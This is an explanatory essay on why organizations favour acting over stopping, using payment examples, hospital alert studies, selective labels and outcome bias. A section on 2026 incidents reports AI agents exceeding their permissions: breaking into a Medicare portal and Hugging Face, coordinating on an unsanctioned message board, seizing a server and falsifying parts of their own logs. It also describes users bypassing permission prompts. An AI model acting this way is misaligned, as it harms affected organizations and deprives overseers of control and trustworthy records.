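# Why organizations reward acting over stopping, and treat refusal as a fault

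## What counts as a halt, a wrong action and an override

Anyone deciding whether to go ahead with something can make two mistakes: stopping needlessly, and going on when they should have stopped. Statisticians call the first a false positive and the second a false negative. The two differ in how much harm they do and in how easily people notice them. A needless stop holds somebody up, and that person usually knows at once what caused the delay, whereas a wrong action can look exactly like a right one for months. Organizations can only praise, blame or repair what they notice, so they may come to favour whoever goes ahead and treat refusal as a fault, without anyone intending it. The same pressure may act on doctors, launch controllers, driverless cars and AI models.

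In 2022, the school district of Utica, New York, saw both mistakes from the same machine. That summer it installed a $4 million weapons detection system in 13 schools from Evolv Technology, a company that markets its scanners as AI. According to The Intercept's *AI Tries (and Fails) to Detect Weapons in Schools* (2023), the system flagged a seven-year-old's lunch box as a bomb. It also failed to detect a law enforcement officer's service revolver when he walked through twice at a parents' night, and a hunting-style knife that a 17-year-old brought in on Halloween and used to stab a fellow student. People notice an alarm as soon as it sounds, but the missed revolver came to light only because the officer wondered why nothing had happened. A visitor with a reason to hide his gun would have kept quiet, and nobody would have known that day that the system had missed it.

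Needless alarms can reach the news within days. *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun*, by Tsui and Sottile for CNN, describes how armed police in Baltimore County, Maryland, handcuffed and searched a high school student after an AI system flagged his empty bag of chips as a possible firearm. County officials called for a review that week. School safety staff had quickly established that he had no weapon, so the anger was partly about what people did after the alarm.

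### Forms of halt

A halt occurs whenever a person or system stops, declines, withholds an answer or asks for confirmation instead of going on. The simplest form is stopping, as when a driver brakes, a launch director holds the countdown or a bank's software freezes a transfer.

A refusal occurs when an AI system declines a request or a safeguard around it blocks the request. An abstention occurs when a system says it does not know instead of giving an answer. Researchers often treat the two as one. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the field by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), defines abstention as any refusal to answer a query, whether the model lacks the knowledge or the answer could do harm. It scores three things from 0 to 1: how answerable the question is, how confident the model is in its answer, and how well the question and the answer fit human values. The system abstains fully if any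 score is 0 and answers fully if all three are 1. Otherwise, the designer chooses a rule for combining the scores, and the result may be a partial abstention, such as a reply that disclaims any answer and then offers a guess.

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) defines abstention more narrowly, as giving no definitive answer to a query that the model cannot reliably resolve. This definition is more useful here because it separates abstention from refusal. A system abstains needlessly when it misjudges its own knowledge, and refuses needlessly when it misjudges the danger in a request.

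Even in the narrow sense, a borderline reply can count as an abstention in one study and not in another. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of how language models handle unanswerable questions, uses a second model as judge. It instructs the judge to count a reply as an abstention if the reply admits ignorance, expresses high uncertainty or points out a problem in the question, but not if it answers the question as written without enough caveats. Wen and colleagues exclude replies that ignore or reframe the question, which they class as failures to follow instructions.

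Asking for confirmation hands the decision to somebody else. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, shows permission prompts before it runs certain commands, and the model also pauses on its own to ask questions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reported Anthropic's breakdown of the pauses the model initiated. The model stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to gather diagnostic information or test results in 21%, to clarify a vague request in 13% and to ask for missing credentials or access in 12%. Only 11% of the pauses were requests for approval before acting. Most of these halts were part of doing the job properly, so a user who trained the model out of them would lose more than a safety check.

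### Forms of override

An override means continuing despite a halt. Someone can approve the action, dismiss the warning, switch the check off, or raise its threshold so that fewer cases trigger it. Approving and dismissing each deal with one halt at a time and can leave a log entry. Switching the check off or raising its threshold prevents later halts, so a count of overrides will miss that effect.

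Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts bypassed, and 62% of users have either bypassed them or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text commands that can change almost anything on a computer. Nearly half of active command-line users have written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance. For 5% of users the rule covers every command, and for another 43% it is broad enough to have practically the same effect. Anthropic published these figures while announcing an automated reviewer to replace the prompts, so it had a reason to make human approval look bad. The counts are less open to this bias than Anthropic's interpretation that many users click through by reflex.

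Vendors and managers also override halts. In the Hemet school district in California, false alarms from Evolv's scanners slowed students entering school. In an email obtained by The Intercept, an Evolv customer manager told the district that staff only had to clear the threat, not work out what had set off the scanner. She also advised against sending students back through unless necessary.

Computer logs can undercount overrides. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, studied medication warnings in the emergency department of a large hospital in Seoul. These warnings barely count as halts, because they appear beside the order and the doctor can continue without responding. In an earlier study, the group used computer logs, counted an override whenever the order stayed unchanged after an alert, and found a rate of 61.9%. For the new study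 they also read the patients' records, and found that many doctors had dropped the order and later entered the same one again. When they counted any identical order within 48 hours as an override, the rate was 92.9%. Part of that rise has other causes, because the hospital had changed the database behind the alerts and the researchers had deliberately picked drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode. But the new sample also shows the undercount, since at least 155 of the 182 alerts listed as heeded in the log were overrides.

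### The four outcomes

In an invented example, an AI system handles 10,000 payments a month for a company. One hundred of them should not be made, for example because they are duplicates or are based on forged invoices. The base rate, which is the share of all cases that are bad, is therefore 1%. The system halts on 90 of the 100 bad payments and on 5% of the 9,900 good ones.

| Outcome | Payments a month | Trace |
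|---|---|---|
| Correct action: a good payment goes out | 9,405 | A routine entry, and a payee with no reason to call |
| Wrong action: a bad payment goes out | 10 | The same routine entry, until somebody notices the loss |
| Correct halt: the system stops a bad payment | 90 | An entry for the halt, and a loss that never happens |
| False halt: the system stops a good payment | 495 | An entry for the halt, and a payee waiting for money |

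On the day, the company sees only 585 halts and 9,415 completed payments, not these four groups. It soon learns which halts were false, because suppliers call to ask where their money is. Somebody has to investigate to recognize a correct halt, and even then the company can only estimate the loss it avoided. The 10 wrong payments look just like the 9,405 correct ones. What happens to them depends on the found share, which is the share of wrong actions that anyone ever discovers and traces to their source, and on the detection lag, which is the time before someone able to respond finds out.

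Only 90 of the 585 halts are correct, fewer than one in six, although the system catches nine in ten bad payments. Whether the 495 mistaken delays are worse than the 10 lost payments depends on how long the delays last and how large the payments are.

An override can move a case from one row of the table to another. If the company's staff approved every halted payment, the 495 good payments and the 90 bad ones would all go out after a short delay. The company would have 100 wrong payments a month, as many as with no check, though 90 of them would have a named approver.

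Systems that answer questions need one more category, because a model can give a wrong answer to an answerable question, an error with no counterpart among the payments. Wen and colleagues use a five-cell table and derive two error rates from it. The over-abstention rate is how often the model abstained on questions it should have answered; for the payments, it is 495 out of 9,900, or 5%. The missed-abstention rate is how often the model answered when it should have abstained; for the payments, it is 10 out of 100, or 10%. The second rate also counts wrong answers to answerable questions, on the reasoning that a model about to be wrong should have abstained. Whether an answer was a wrong action therefore depends on whether the model could answer correctly as well as on what the user asked.

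The table is hard to fill in for real cases. In the Seoul study, a physician, a pharmacist and a nurse reviewed 382 alerts and judged both the alert and the doctor's response. They found 28 alerts (7.3%) relevant to the patient, of which doctors had heeded 13 and overridden 15. Another 340 alerts were irrelevant, and the doctors had been right to override them. In 8 cases the alert was irrelevant and the response was also inappropriate, and in 6 the panel could not judge the response. The reviewers' agreement was only moderate on the alerts and fair on the responses, so the sorting was partly a matter of opinion even with the patient's full record. Doctors placed 374,133 medication orders in the period, and the software raised 39,286 alerts. Because all 382 cases began with an alert, the sample could not include harmful orders that set off none.

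### The claim and what would count against it

The claim to be tested is that halts draw more attention than wrong actions that do as much harm or more, and that this difference makes override habitual.

Complaint totals are little use for testing the first part of the claim. In the payment example, false halts outnumber wrong payments by almost fifty to one, so they would produce most of the complaints even if the company gave every mistake equal attention. The test has to compare individual false halts with individual wrong actions of similar cost. Audits would count against the claim if they showed that organizations find most wrong actions quickly, trace them to the decision that caused them, and respond as firmly as they do to a delay that cost the same.

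Some of the school evidence already points that way. After the stabbing, Utica took the scanners out of its high schools and spent another $250,000 to replace them. In Dorchester County, Maryland, internal records showed 250 false alarms for every real hit, and the district told The Intercept that it planned to expand the system. One visible miss thus had more effect in Utica than many false halts had in Dorchester. A stabbing does far more harm than a delay at the door, so the comparison does not refute the claim, but it limits it to wrong actions whose harm is less obvious.

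A miss that comes to light can also push an organization towards more halting. In a complaint against Evolv that ended in a proposed settlement, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that officials raised the scanners' sensitivity after the stabbing and got a false alarm rate of 50%. The Intercept instead traces the change to an earlier miss, reporting that Evolv recommended the highest setting before the stabbing, after the officer's revolver went through.

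The second part would be wrong if people overrode false halts and respected correct ones, since that would be judgement rather than habit. A high override rate alone is not enough to tell the two apart. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 hospital studies with override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%, and the share of overrides that reviewers considered appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. The doctors in Seoul overrode 96% of the irrelevant alerts but only 54% of the relevant ones, which suggests judgement, but there were only 28 relevant cases, and relevance was defined partly by whether the alert had helped the doctor. Their logged first reactions seem much less discerning, since 7% of the alerts they passed over at once were relevant, compared with 7.7% of those they at first seemed to heed.

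The habit of approving prompts should also grow with exposure. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one permission prompt showed a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6%) blocked it. The share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with habit, although the testers had no code of their own at risk. Claude Code's ordinary users, however, reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, so their readiness to say yes seems limited to one kind of prompt. Experienced users also shift their supervision from approving actions to interrupting the agent. The Decoder reported that they let over 40% of sessions run with full automatic approval, compared with about 20% for new users, but interrupted the agent in about 9% of work steps, compared with 5%.

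None of this yet shows that unequal attention is the cause. People may override by habit because most of the halts they meet are false, and they might do so even if nobody complained about delays. Separating the two explanations would require comparing workplaces where halts are equally often false but delays bring complaints in only some. If people overrode halts just as routinely in both groups, the second part of the claim would be wrong.

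## Why halts are noticed and wrong actions often are not

A false halt and a wrong action can harm an organization equally but come to its managers' attention in very different ways. This depends on when the harm appears, who feels it, whether someone is clearly responsible for it, and whether anyone reads the record of it.

A false halt causes trouble immediately. In the payment example, a supplier whose invoice the system has stopped is short of money that day, and the trouble ends when somebody releases the payment. A duplicate payment also costs the company money from the day it goes out, but nobody notices until the accounts fail to balance or the supplier admits it. Both patterns have exceptions. When a car fails to brake for a wall, the mistake is obvious at once, and a supplier tired of frozen payments may raise its prices a year later, when nobody will connect the increase with the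 payment check.

A delay also affects someone who has good reason to complain. The loss from a wrong payment comes out of a budget, where a couple of thousand dollars may look like ordinary spending, and the only outsider who knows about it may be the forger. Sometimes a wrong action harms people outside the organization who don't know that it affected them.

A halt is easy to trace because one person or one program stopped the case. A wrong payment has passed through the employee who ordered the goods, the manager who signed for them, the clerk who entered the invoice and the software that let it through, and each handled it like any correct payment. Whoever investigates the loss has to retrace all of those steps to find one that should have gone differently.

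Most companies record both mistaken halts and wrong actions, but they review only the halts. Somebody has to clear the queue of 585 halts, while nobody has to look again at the 9,415 completed payments, which include the 10 wrong ones. An auditor who checks 100 completed payments at random has about a one in ten chance of finding any of the wrong ones.

### Why a correct halt cannot prove itself

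Even an attentive organization has trouble crediting its checks, because a halt prevents the event that would have shown whether the halt was right. In the standard example, bail, a judge who releases a defendant finds out whether he comes back to court, but a judge who detains him never learns whether he would have. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*. Past decisions determine which outcomes can be observed, so the cases with known outcomes are not a random sample of all cases. As D’Amour (2025) describes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, anyone who wants to improve on current practice therefore has to judge a new way of deciding with data from the old one.

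A statistician might try to estimate whether detained defendants would have returned to court by finding similar defendants who were released. But the judge may have noticed something in court that affects whether a defendant returns and isn't in the data. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such factors leads to inaccurate predictions and misleading evaluations. Matching also requires that every kind of case has some chance of going ahead. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that this assumption is rarely reasonable, because the cases that experts find easiest to stop never appear in the data. The halts that every expert agrees on, which are plausibly among the best ones, therefore leave the least evidence.

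Medicine has a similar problem called verification bias, which arises when only some patients get the definitive test for a disease, so nobody knows how many of the others had it. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) cites 1983 work on it by Begg and Greenes. The bias can make a check look better than it is, as well as hide its benefits. If the payment company investigated every halt but traced only 2% of its wrong payments, each month it would know of 90 bad payments the system had stopped and, on average, 0.2 it had missed. The system would seem to catch 99.8% of bad payments when it catches 90%.

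Bail also shows that false halts are not always the visible mistakes. A detained defendant who would have come back to court cannot prove it, so a mistaken detention looks the same as a correct one, and only mistaken releases come to light. With payments, the mistaken halts are the ones that come to light, because a halt is temporary. Somebody checks the details, finds that the supplier's complaint was justified, and pays the invoice. The tendency to notice halts more than wrong actions should therefore be strongest where someone can soon establish whether a halt was needed. Where a halt is final, an organization may have more reason to fear acting than stopping.

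A related idea from the study of organizations, the hot stove effect, is named after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too. In *Adaptation as information restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) offer it as an explanation of why people and organizations seem averse to risk and change. They show that learners can end up looking cautious simply by repeating whatever has worked, though such caution is usually attributed to character or culture. Denrell describes the mechanism in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*. Learners who overrate an option keep choosing it and discover their mistake, but those who underrate it avoid it and so never find out they were wrong.

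Suppose a hundred companies try a new supplier, and one in ten of its invoices is bad. Each company drops the supplier if the first invoice is bad and otherwise keeps it permanently. Ten companies leave, convinced that every invoice is bad, and the other 90 stay long enough to learn the true rate of 10%. On average, the hundred companies believe that 19% of the invoices are bad, nearly double the true rate, although none of them reasoned unusually badly from what it saw.

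This bias can lead to too little stopping, even though it seems to predict too much, because checks are also options that a company can try and abandon. A company that installs the payment system, gets 495 false halts in the first month and switches it off is left with a low opinion of the system and no new evidence that might improve it. Keeping the system for a few payments would help only partly, since Denrell finds that the bias also affects learners who merely sample the worse-looking option less often.

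The bad payments that go out after the switch-off could still correct the company's opinion, but only if somebody finds them. Meyer and Zwiebel (2007), in *Learning and Self-Reinforcing Behavior*, model a decision-maker who learns more with every opportunity accepted and loses the accumulated information with every rejection. The model fits a company that gets to know a supplier by paying it, but it fits much less well when the company doesn't hear about the harm its actions cause, because it may then count each undiscovered loss as a success. The hot stove effect can therefore teach people to stop too often when wrong actions bring quick and painful results, or to override halts when false halts bring them.

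### The break-even found share

Overriding halts can look like the better policy when a company finds few of its wrong payments. For example, a false halt might cost $20 and a wrong payment $2,000, but the company might trace only 2% of its wrong payments to the decision that let them through.

| Monthly cost | Halts respected | All halts overridden |
|---|---|---|
| False halts | $9,900 | $0 |
| Wrong payments | $20,000 | $200,000 |
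| **True total** | **$29,900** | **$200,000** |
| Wrong payments that the company traces (2%) | $400 | $4,000 |
| **Visible total** | **$10,300** | **$4,000** |

Respecting the halts saves $170,100 a month. A manager who goes by the visible totals would conclude that it wastes $6,300.

The comparison turns round as the company traces more of its losses. If *f* is the found share, the visible cost is $9,900 + *f* × $20,000 with halts respected and *f* × $200,000 with all halts overridden. The two are equal when

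*f* = (495 × $20) / (90 × $2,000) = 9,900 / 180,000 = 5.5%.

The share of wrong payments found is calculated from only the 90 that the system would have stopped, because the other 10 go wrong under either policy. If less than 5.5% of those 90 are found, overriding the system looks cheaper, although it actually costs nearly seven times as much.

The same result follows from two ratios. The system makes 5.5 false halts for every correct one, and a false halt costs a hundredth as much as a wrong payment. Multiplying the two gives 5.5%, the share of its wrong payments the company must trace before the check seems worth keeping. Halving the false halts would halve that share. If each false halt cost $100 instead of $20, the share would rise to 27.5%. At about $364 it would reach 100%, and above that, overriding every halt really would be cheaper. A company that overrides every halt may therefore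 have judged its costs correctly, even if it finds few of its mistakes.

Detection lag matters most just after a change of policy. If wrong payments take six months to surface, a company that starts overriding in January saves $9,900 a month right away but sees no extra losses until July, even if it eventually traces them all. Anyone reviewing the change at the end of March would judge it a success.

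The calculation gives a dollar of delay and a dollar of traced loss equal weight, but managers may find the traced loss more alarming, since one traced payment to a forger might bring an investigation and a newspaper story. If they gave traced losses ten times the weight, the break-even share would fall to 0.55%, and even a company that traced only 2% would keep the check. Audits can also raise the share a company traces. The model shows only that rare discovery is enough to make a bad policy look good, even if nobody is lazy or dishonest. It is hard to establish whether discovery is that rare in practice, because nobody can count undiscovered wrong actions.

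### AI agents' unauthorized actions in 2026

It is uncommon to know both when a wrong action happened and when it was discovered, but AI companies published several such cases in 2026. In these cases, AI agents (models that carry out long computer tasks with little supervision) had entered systems without permission. All of the cases happened during training or testing, when the models ran without the full safeguards of public products.

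The dates below for Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, come from a technical report by OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws its timeline from emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament. The dates for Anthropic's models are the company's own, as reported in Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*.

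| Incident | Action | Discovery by the AI company | Affected party aware | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent enters Australian Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 11 September | 24 September |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July | 16 July (Hugging Face), 21 July (OpenAI) |
| Anthropic models enter systems of three organizations | From April | By 24 July | 27 July at the latest | 30 July |

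In the Medicare case, OpenAI had asked an experimental model to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. According to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026), the model had trouble getting the information and then took unauthorized steps that led it to material beyond the public pages. It should have stopped and reported that it could not find the figures.

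The breach became public 97 days later. Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI's security team documented it, during a retrospective review of billions of runs. At least another 29 passed before OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff found it about a day and a half later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach 13 days after that. Somebody at OpenAI therefore knew about the breach for at least 43 of the 97 days. That part of the delay came from slow reporting and is not evidence that the breach was hard to see.

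What had happened remained unclear even after the activity was discovered. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. The company's later statement, as reported in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. The same review found activity at three other Australian bodies. At the Victorian Department of Health, agents had found and used an exposed access key, and OpenAI said it was unclear how far the information should have been accessible. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, they had downloaded material that seemed to be public, but had also tried and failed to get around access controls. Some of these cases are therefore hard to classify as right or wrong actions, even with the logs available.

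Hugging Face did much better, which counts against any claim that wrong actions generally stay hidden. It disclosed the attack three days after the intrusion ended, though The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that it did not yet know who was responsible. The harm occurred inside its own systems, where its staff could look for it. The attack was also very large. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, counted roughly 1,200 agents on an unsanctioned message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. A victim has much less to notice when a single agent reads a few files on a statistics portal.

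Information spread more slowly inside OpenAI. Agents began leaving one another messages on a shared software server on 12 May. An internal team observed the activity around 26 May, and a security alert led responders to it on 27 June. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation run did not need to stop. On 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents still did not know that the message board existed. Detection therefore took about 14 days, 46 days or at least 55 days, depending on who counts as able to respond. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. Finding a larger share of the signs would not have fixed the failure to act on those it had already found.

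The same server allows a rough comparison between a stoppage and a wrong action. Agents gained administrator control of it on 26 June, and the alert the next day led to no halt. Responders failed to recognize the takeover during the eight days that the server kept working. Late on 4 July the agents' traffic made the server unavailable, and within a day responders had opened a security incident, recognized the takeover and taken the server offline. This is one case, and the outage was an accident, not a decision to stop, so it can only illustrate the claim. The comparison does hold the company, the machine and the agents constant.

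The clearest example of a record that nobody had read comes from Anthropic. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Claude models that reached the internet during security tests and gained access to the real systems of three organizations. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The review covered more than 141,000 evaluation runs, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic had identified all three incidents by the next day, but at least twelve weeks had passed between the earliest incident and the start of the review. Two of the three organizations had not noticed the intrusions themselves, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests*, a summary of Anthropic's disclosure on the news site State of AI.

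Most of these dates come from the companies that made the mistakes. METR's investigators examined transcripts and messages at OpenAI, mostly from 7 to 13 July, but OpenAI's own investigation process was outside their scope and they did not see the company's report before it came out. They can therefore confirm much of what the agents did but very little about when OpenAI learned of it. Their data lacked a small fraction of the relevant activity, and they had to rely on AI agents, which they considered often unreliable, for much of the reading. A wrong payment stays in the ledger as the clerk entered it, but in roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, agents had falsified parts of their own record, though only on a small scale.

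The cases drew a great deal of attention once they became public. Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had taken "way too long" to notify Australia, and announced a taskforce (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*). OpenAI apologized in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew to Sydney to face a parliamentary inquiry (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). Both companies also halted some of their own work. A needless pause in a test run would be very unlikely to have involved a prime minister. In these cases, the response to the wrong actions was delayed, but it was severe.

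The table leaves out any similar actions that nobody has discovered yet. Its lags probably understate the usual delay, because an incident from the same months that took longer to discover would not be in it yet. The discoveries were also linked. Hugging Face noticed an attack on itself, OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, and that disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its transcripts. OpenAI then reviewed its earlier runs and found the Australian breaches. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion, an alert at OpenAI on 19 July might still have led to the other discoveries, because it concerned the agents' activity on OpenAI's own servers. Without the alert or Hugging Face's discovery, the Medicare breach and Anthropic's three incidents might have gone unnoticed in the logs for much longer.

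## How rewards and blame fall on the person who stops

The company loses the $20 that a delay costs when a clerk holds back a good payment, and the $2,000 when a clerk lets a forged invoice through. The clerk's own gains and losses come through pay, promotion and blame. Even a company that traced every wrong payment could therefore teach its staff to override halts, if it rewarded them for something other than getting payments right.

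### Pay for output

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. In one example, a factory worker has to produce goods and look after the machine. If the factory pays per item, the worker may neglect the machine.

In a simple version of the model, the wage is a fixed sum plus a bonus of α for each unit of measured output. The worker divides the day between output and care, and how tiring the day is depends only on the total hours worked. Without a bonus, the worker will still work up to some limit and doesn't mind how those hours are split, so they split them as the employer asks. With even a small bonus, an hour of output earns more than an hour of care and is no more tiring, so the worker spends every hour on output.

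Suppose a clerk will work eight hours a day for a fixed wage. Processing payments for *p* hours is worth $100 × √*p* to the company, and checking them for *c* hours prevents losses of $100 × √*c*. The first hour of either task is therefore worth more than the fifth. Fatigue from overtime is as bad for the clerk as losing $2.50 × (extra hours)². A bonus of $10 for each hour's worth of processing makes two extra hours worthwhile for the clerk.

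| Each day | Fixed wage | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent processing | 4 | 10 |
| Hours spent checking | 4 | 0 |
| Value of processing | $200 | $316 |
| Losses prevented by checking | $200 | $0 |
| Clerk's fatigue | $0 | −$10 |
| **Total** | **$400** | **$306** |

The table omits the bonus payment because it only moves $100 from the company to the clerk. Processing, the one thing the company measures, rises by 58%, while the total falls by nearly a quarter. No other bonus rate would bring the total above about $309.

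Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a formula for tasks that compete less completely. With output as task 1 and care as task 2, the best bonus rate is

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + *r*σ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more output and a little more care. C₁₂ is how much extra effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other, and C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how much it raises the cost of further effort on the same task. The worker's aversion to risk, *r*, and the noise in the measurement, σ², both lower the bonus rate. If C₁₂ is positive, the bonus should shrink as care becomes more valuable, and it can turn negative. But if C₁₂ is negative, because careful work also makes processing easier, paying for output increases care too. The harm that paying for output does to care therefore depends on whether checking takes effort away from processing, as it does when a clerk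 who halts has to telephone a supplier.

The employer in this model understands the problem and so pays a fixed wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom wanted to explain why bonuses are rarer than older theories predicted, and their evidence is about that question. For example, electronics companies tended to employ their own sales staff where individual sales were hard to measure. The model predicts overrides only where an employer pays for output without realizing how this affects care. It can also predict too much caution, because a worker who owns the machine may spend too long looking after it.

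### Credit for rescues

Promotion can reward output even where pay does not. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) uses four feedback loops to describe how this happens. When output falls short, managers can press people to spend more time producing, which helps immediately (the "Work Harder" loop). They can also have people maintain machines, train, and remove the causes of defects, which helps more but takes months or years (the "Work Smarter" loop).

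People under pressure soon run out of spare hours, so they skip maintenance and training to keep producing. Output rises immediately, and the process deteriorates only later (the "Shortcuts" loop). A worse process then leaves even less time for maintenance, which makes the process worse still (the "Reinvestment" loop). The Reinvestment loop can also run the other way, since improving the process frees time for further improvement. Repenning and Sterman call the downward version the capability trap.

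A supervisor at a car company described the trap to them as a refusal to stop. Her team leaders had to hit their "pack counts", the number of items they shipped. If someone told them that 20% of their output was garbage and that they should stop the line, they answered that they could not reach the count without "running like crazy". The halt would have been correct, but it would have cost them that day's target. (Toyota's production lines, where a worker can pull a cord to call for a stop, are the usual contrast.)

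Managers may then learn the wrong lesson. In Repenning and Sterman's example, a team needs six more productive hours per person each week, and the manager applies pressure. People find two of those hours by cutting breaks and web-surfing, and take the other four from training and improvement. The manager sees only the increased output and concludes that each person had been slacking for six hours a week, three times the actual figure. When the neglected process fails months later, the manager is likely to blame the staff again.

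Crises also bring some employees to a manager's notice. A person who gets a broken line running is credited with solving, within hours, a problem that everyone saw. If someone had stopped the same line a month earlier to replace a worn part, the manager would have seen only an ordinary month, and perhaps a missed target. An engineer at a car company told Repenning and Sterman that "nobody ever gets credit for fixing problems that never happened", which they used as the title of their paper. A project leader told them that he had risen by delivering programmes under duress. People who rise this way tend to promote others like themselves once they reach senior posts.

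The paper draws on more than a dozen case studies in industries including telecommunications, semiconductors, chemicals, oil and cars. Repenning and Sterman observed the work, interviewed participants and collected records and performance figures. They developed the theory from two improvement programmes at one carmaker. These methods work well for tracing how a habit forms. But the paper has no count of promotions showing how often people who fix problems at the last minute do better than people who prevent them, so its statement that most organizations reward last-minute problem solving rests largely on what people said.

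The evidence that prevention pays is stronger. At the chemical company Du Pont, plants that adopted a maintenance programme cut their direct maintenance costs by an average of 20%, while costs rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that did not. Plants were not assigned to the programme at random, so the adopters may already have been better managed. At a BP refinery in Lima, Ohio, a similar programme raised maintenance costs by 30% in its first six months, but the average time between pump failures eventually rose from 12 months to 58. A manager judged on those six months would have had good reason to abandon the programme.

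### Judging decisions by their results

Performance reviews and inquiries usually take place after the outcome is known. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, tested whether knowing the outcome changes how people rate a decision even when they learn nothing new about the decision from it. They gave 20 students 15 medical cases with all the odds that the decision-maker had. In one, a doctor chose to operate on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would probably add five years to the man's life but killed 8% of patients. The students rated the quality of the doctor's thinking on a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), and the average was 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died.

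Across all the matched cases, success raised the rating by 0.70. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count, and seven said no, yet those seven showed the bias too. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had rated successes higher.

The original study had only twenty students, some of whom remembered their earlier answers and repeated them. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one version. The gap between success and failure was 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original. It was still 0.64 among people who said outcomes should not count, though with a wide margin of error.

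In the payment example, this bias would make overriding look like good judgement. If the staff override all 585 halts in a month, 495 of the payments turn out to be good and 90 wrong. A company that traces 2% of its wrong payments will find about two of those 90, so anyone who judges by results will see about 583 sound decisions and two errors. If the staff had respected the same halts, they would seem to have been wrong 495 times.

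Outcome bias can favour either acting or stopping. Baron and Hershey also had 40 people rate decisions about gambles on a scale from −30 to 30. In one case, a man chose between a certain $200 and an 80% chance of $300. When he took the gamble, they rated his decision 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the certain $200, they rated it 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. So even when the gamble would have won, they rated turning it down above taking it and winning, although the gamble was worth more on average. The other two cases with a certain option showed the same pattern. People who can see the odds and every result may well prefer someone who stops. In the payment company, outcome bias rewards overrides because most of the failures stay hidden. Where failures are easy to see, it can favour stopping. Omission bias, the tendency to blame harmful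 acts more than equally harmful failures to act, can also favour stopping, and comes up in discussions of defensive medicine.

Baron and Hershey point out that a decision's outcome is fair evidence of its quality when the judge does not know what the decision-maker knew. If one clerk's overrides lead to losses far more often than a colleague's, a manager can reasonably suspect that the clerk is ignoring something.

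### Blame for admitting a mistake

Stopping sometimes requires a person to admit their own mistake. In *The Honesty Penalty*, a discussion paper from the Dutch Tinbergen Institute, Sloof, Tait and van de Ven (2026) tested whether fear of blame keeps people from doing so. They expected managers' anger to grow with the gap between what success would have paid and what the team got. If so, workers would hide their mistakes most often when large sums were at stake.

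In one study, 243 people imagined running a small factory where a mechanic had made a servicing mistake. If he admitted it, the factory could still earn $400 that day, but if he hid it, the machine broke down and the factory earned nothing. Participants gave a mechanic who admitted his mistake an average bonus of $874 when a good day was worth $600, but only $674 when a good day was worth $10,000. He still earned more by admitting the mistake, because he got only about $400 if he said nothing and the machine broke down.

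Sloof and colleagues also ran two laboratory experiments with real money. The first had 264 participants, in teams of one manager and two workers. The workers did easy but error-prone tasks, learned privately whether they had made a mistake, and chose whether to report it. The manager then picked an ambitious project or a backup. The ambitious project paid each member €10 or €20 if it succeeded and €2 if it failed, and the backup always paid €4. The ambitious project always failed if either worker had made a mistake, and it failed one time in five even without one, so a worwho hid a mistake could blame the failure on chance. A report effectively stopped the ambitious project, because managers nearly always switched to the backup when they received one. Managers could also fine the two workers up to €2 in total.

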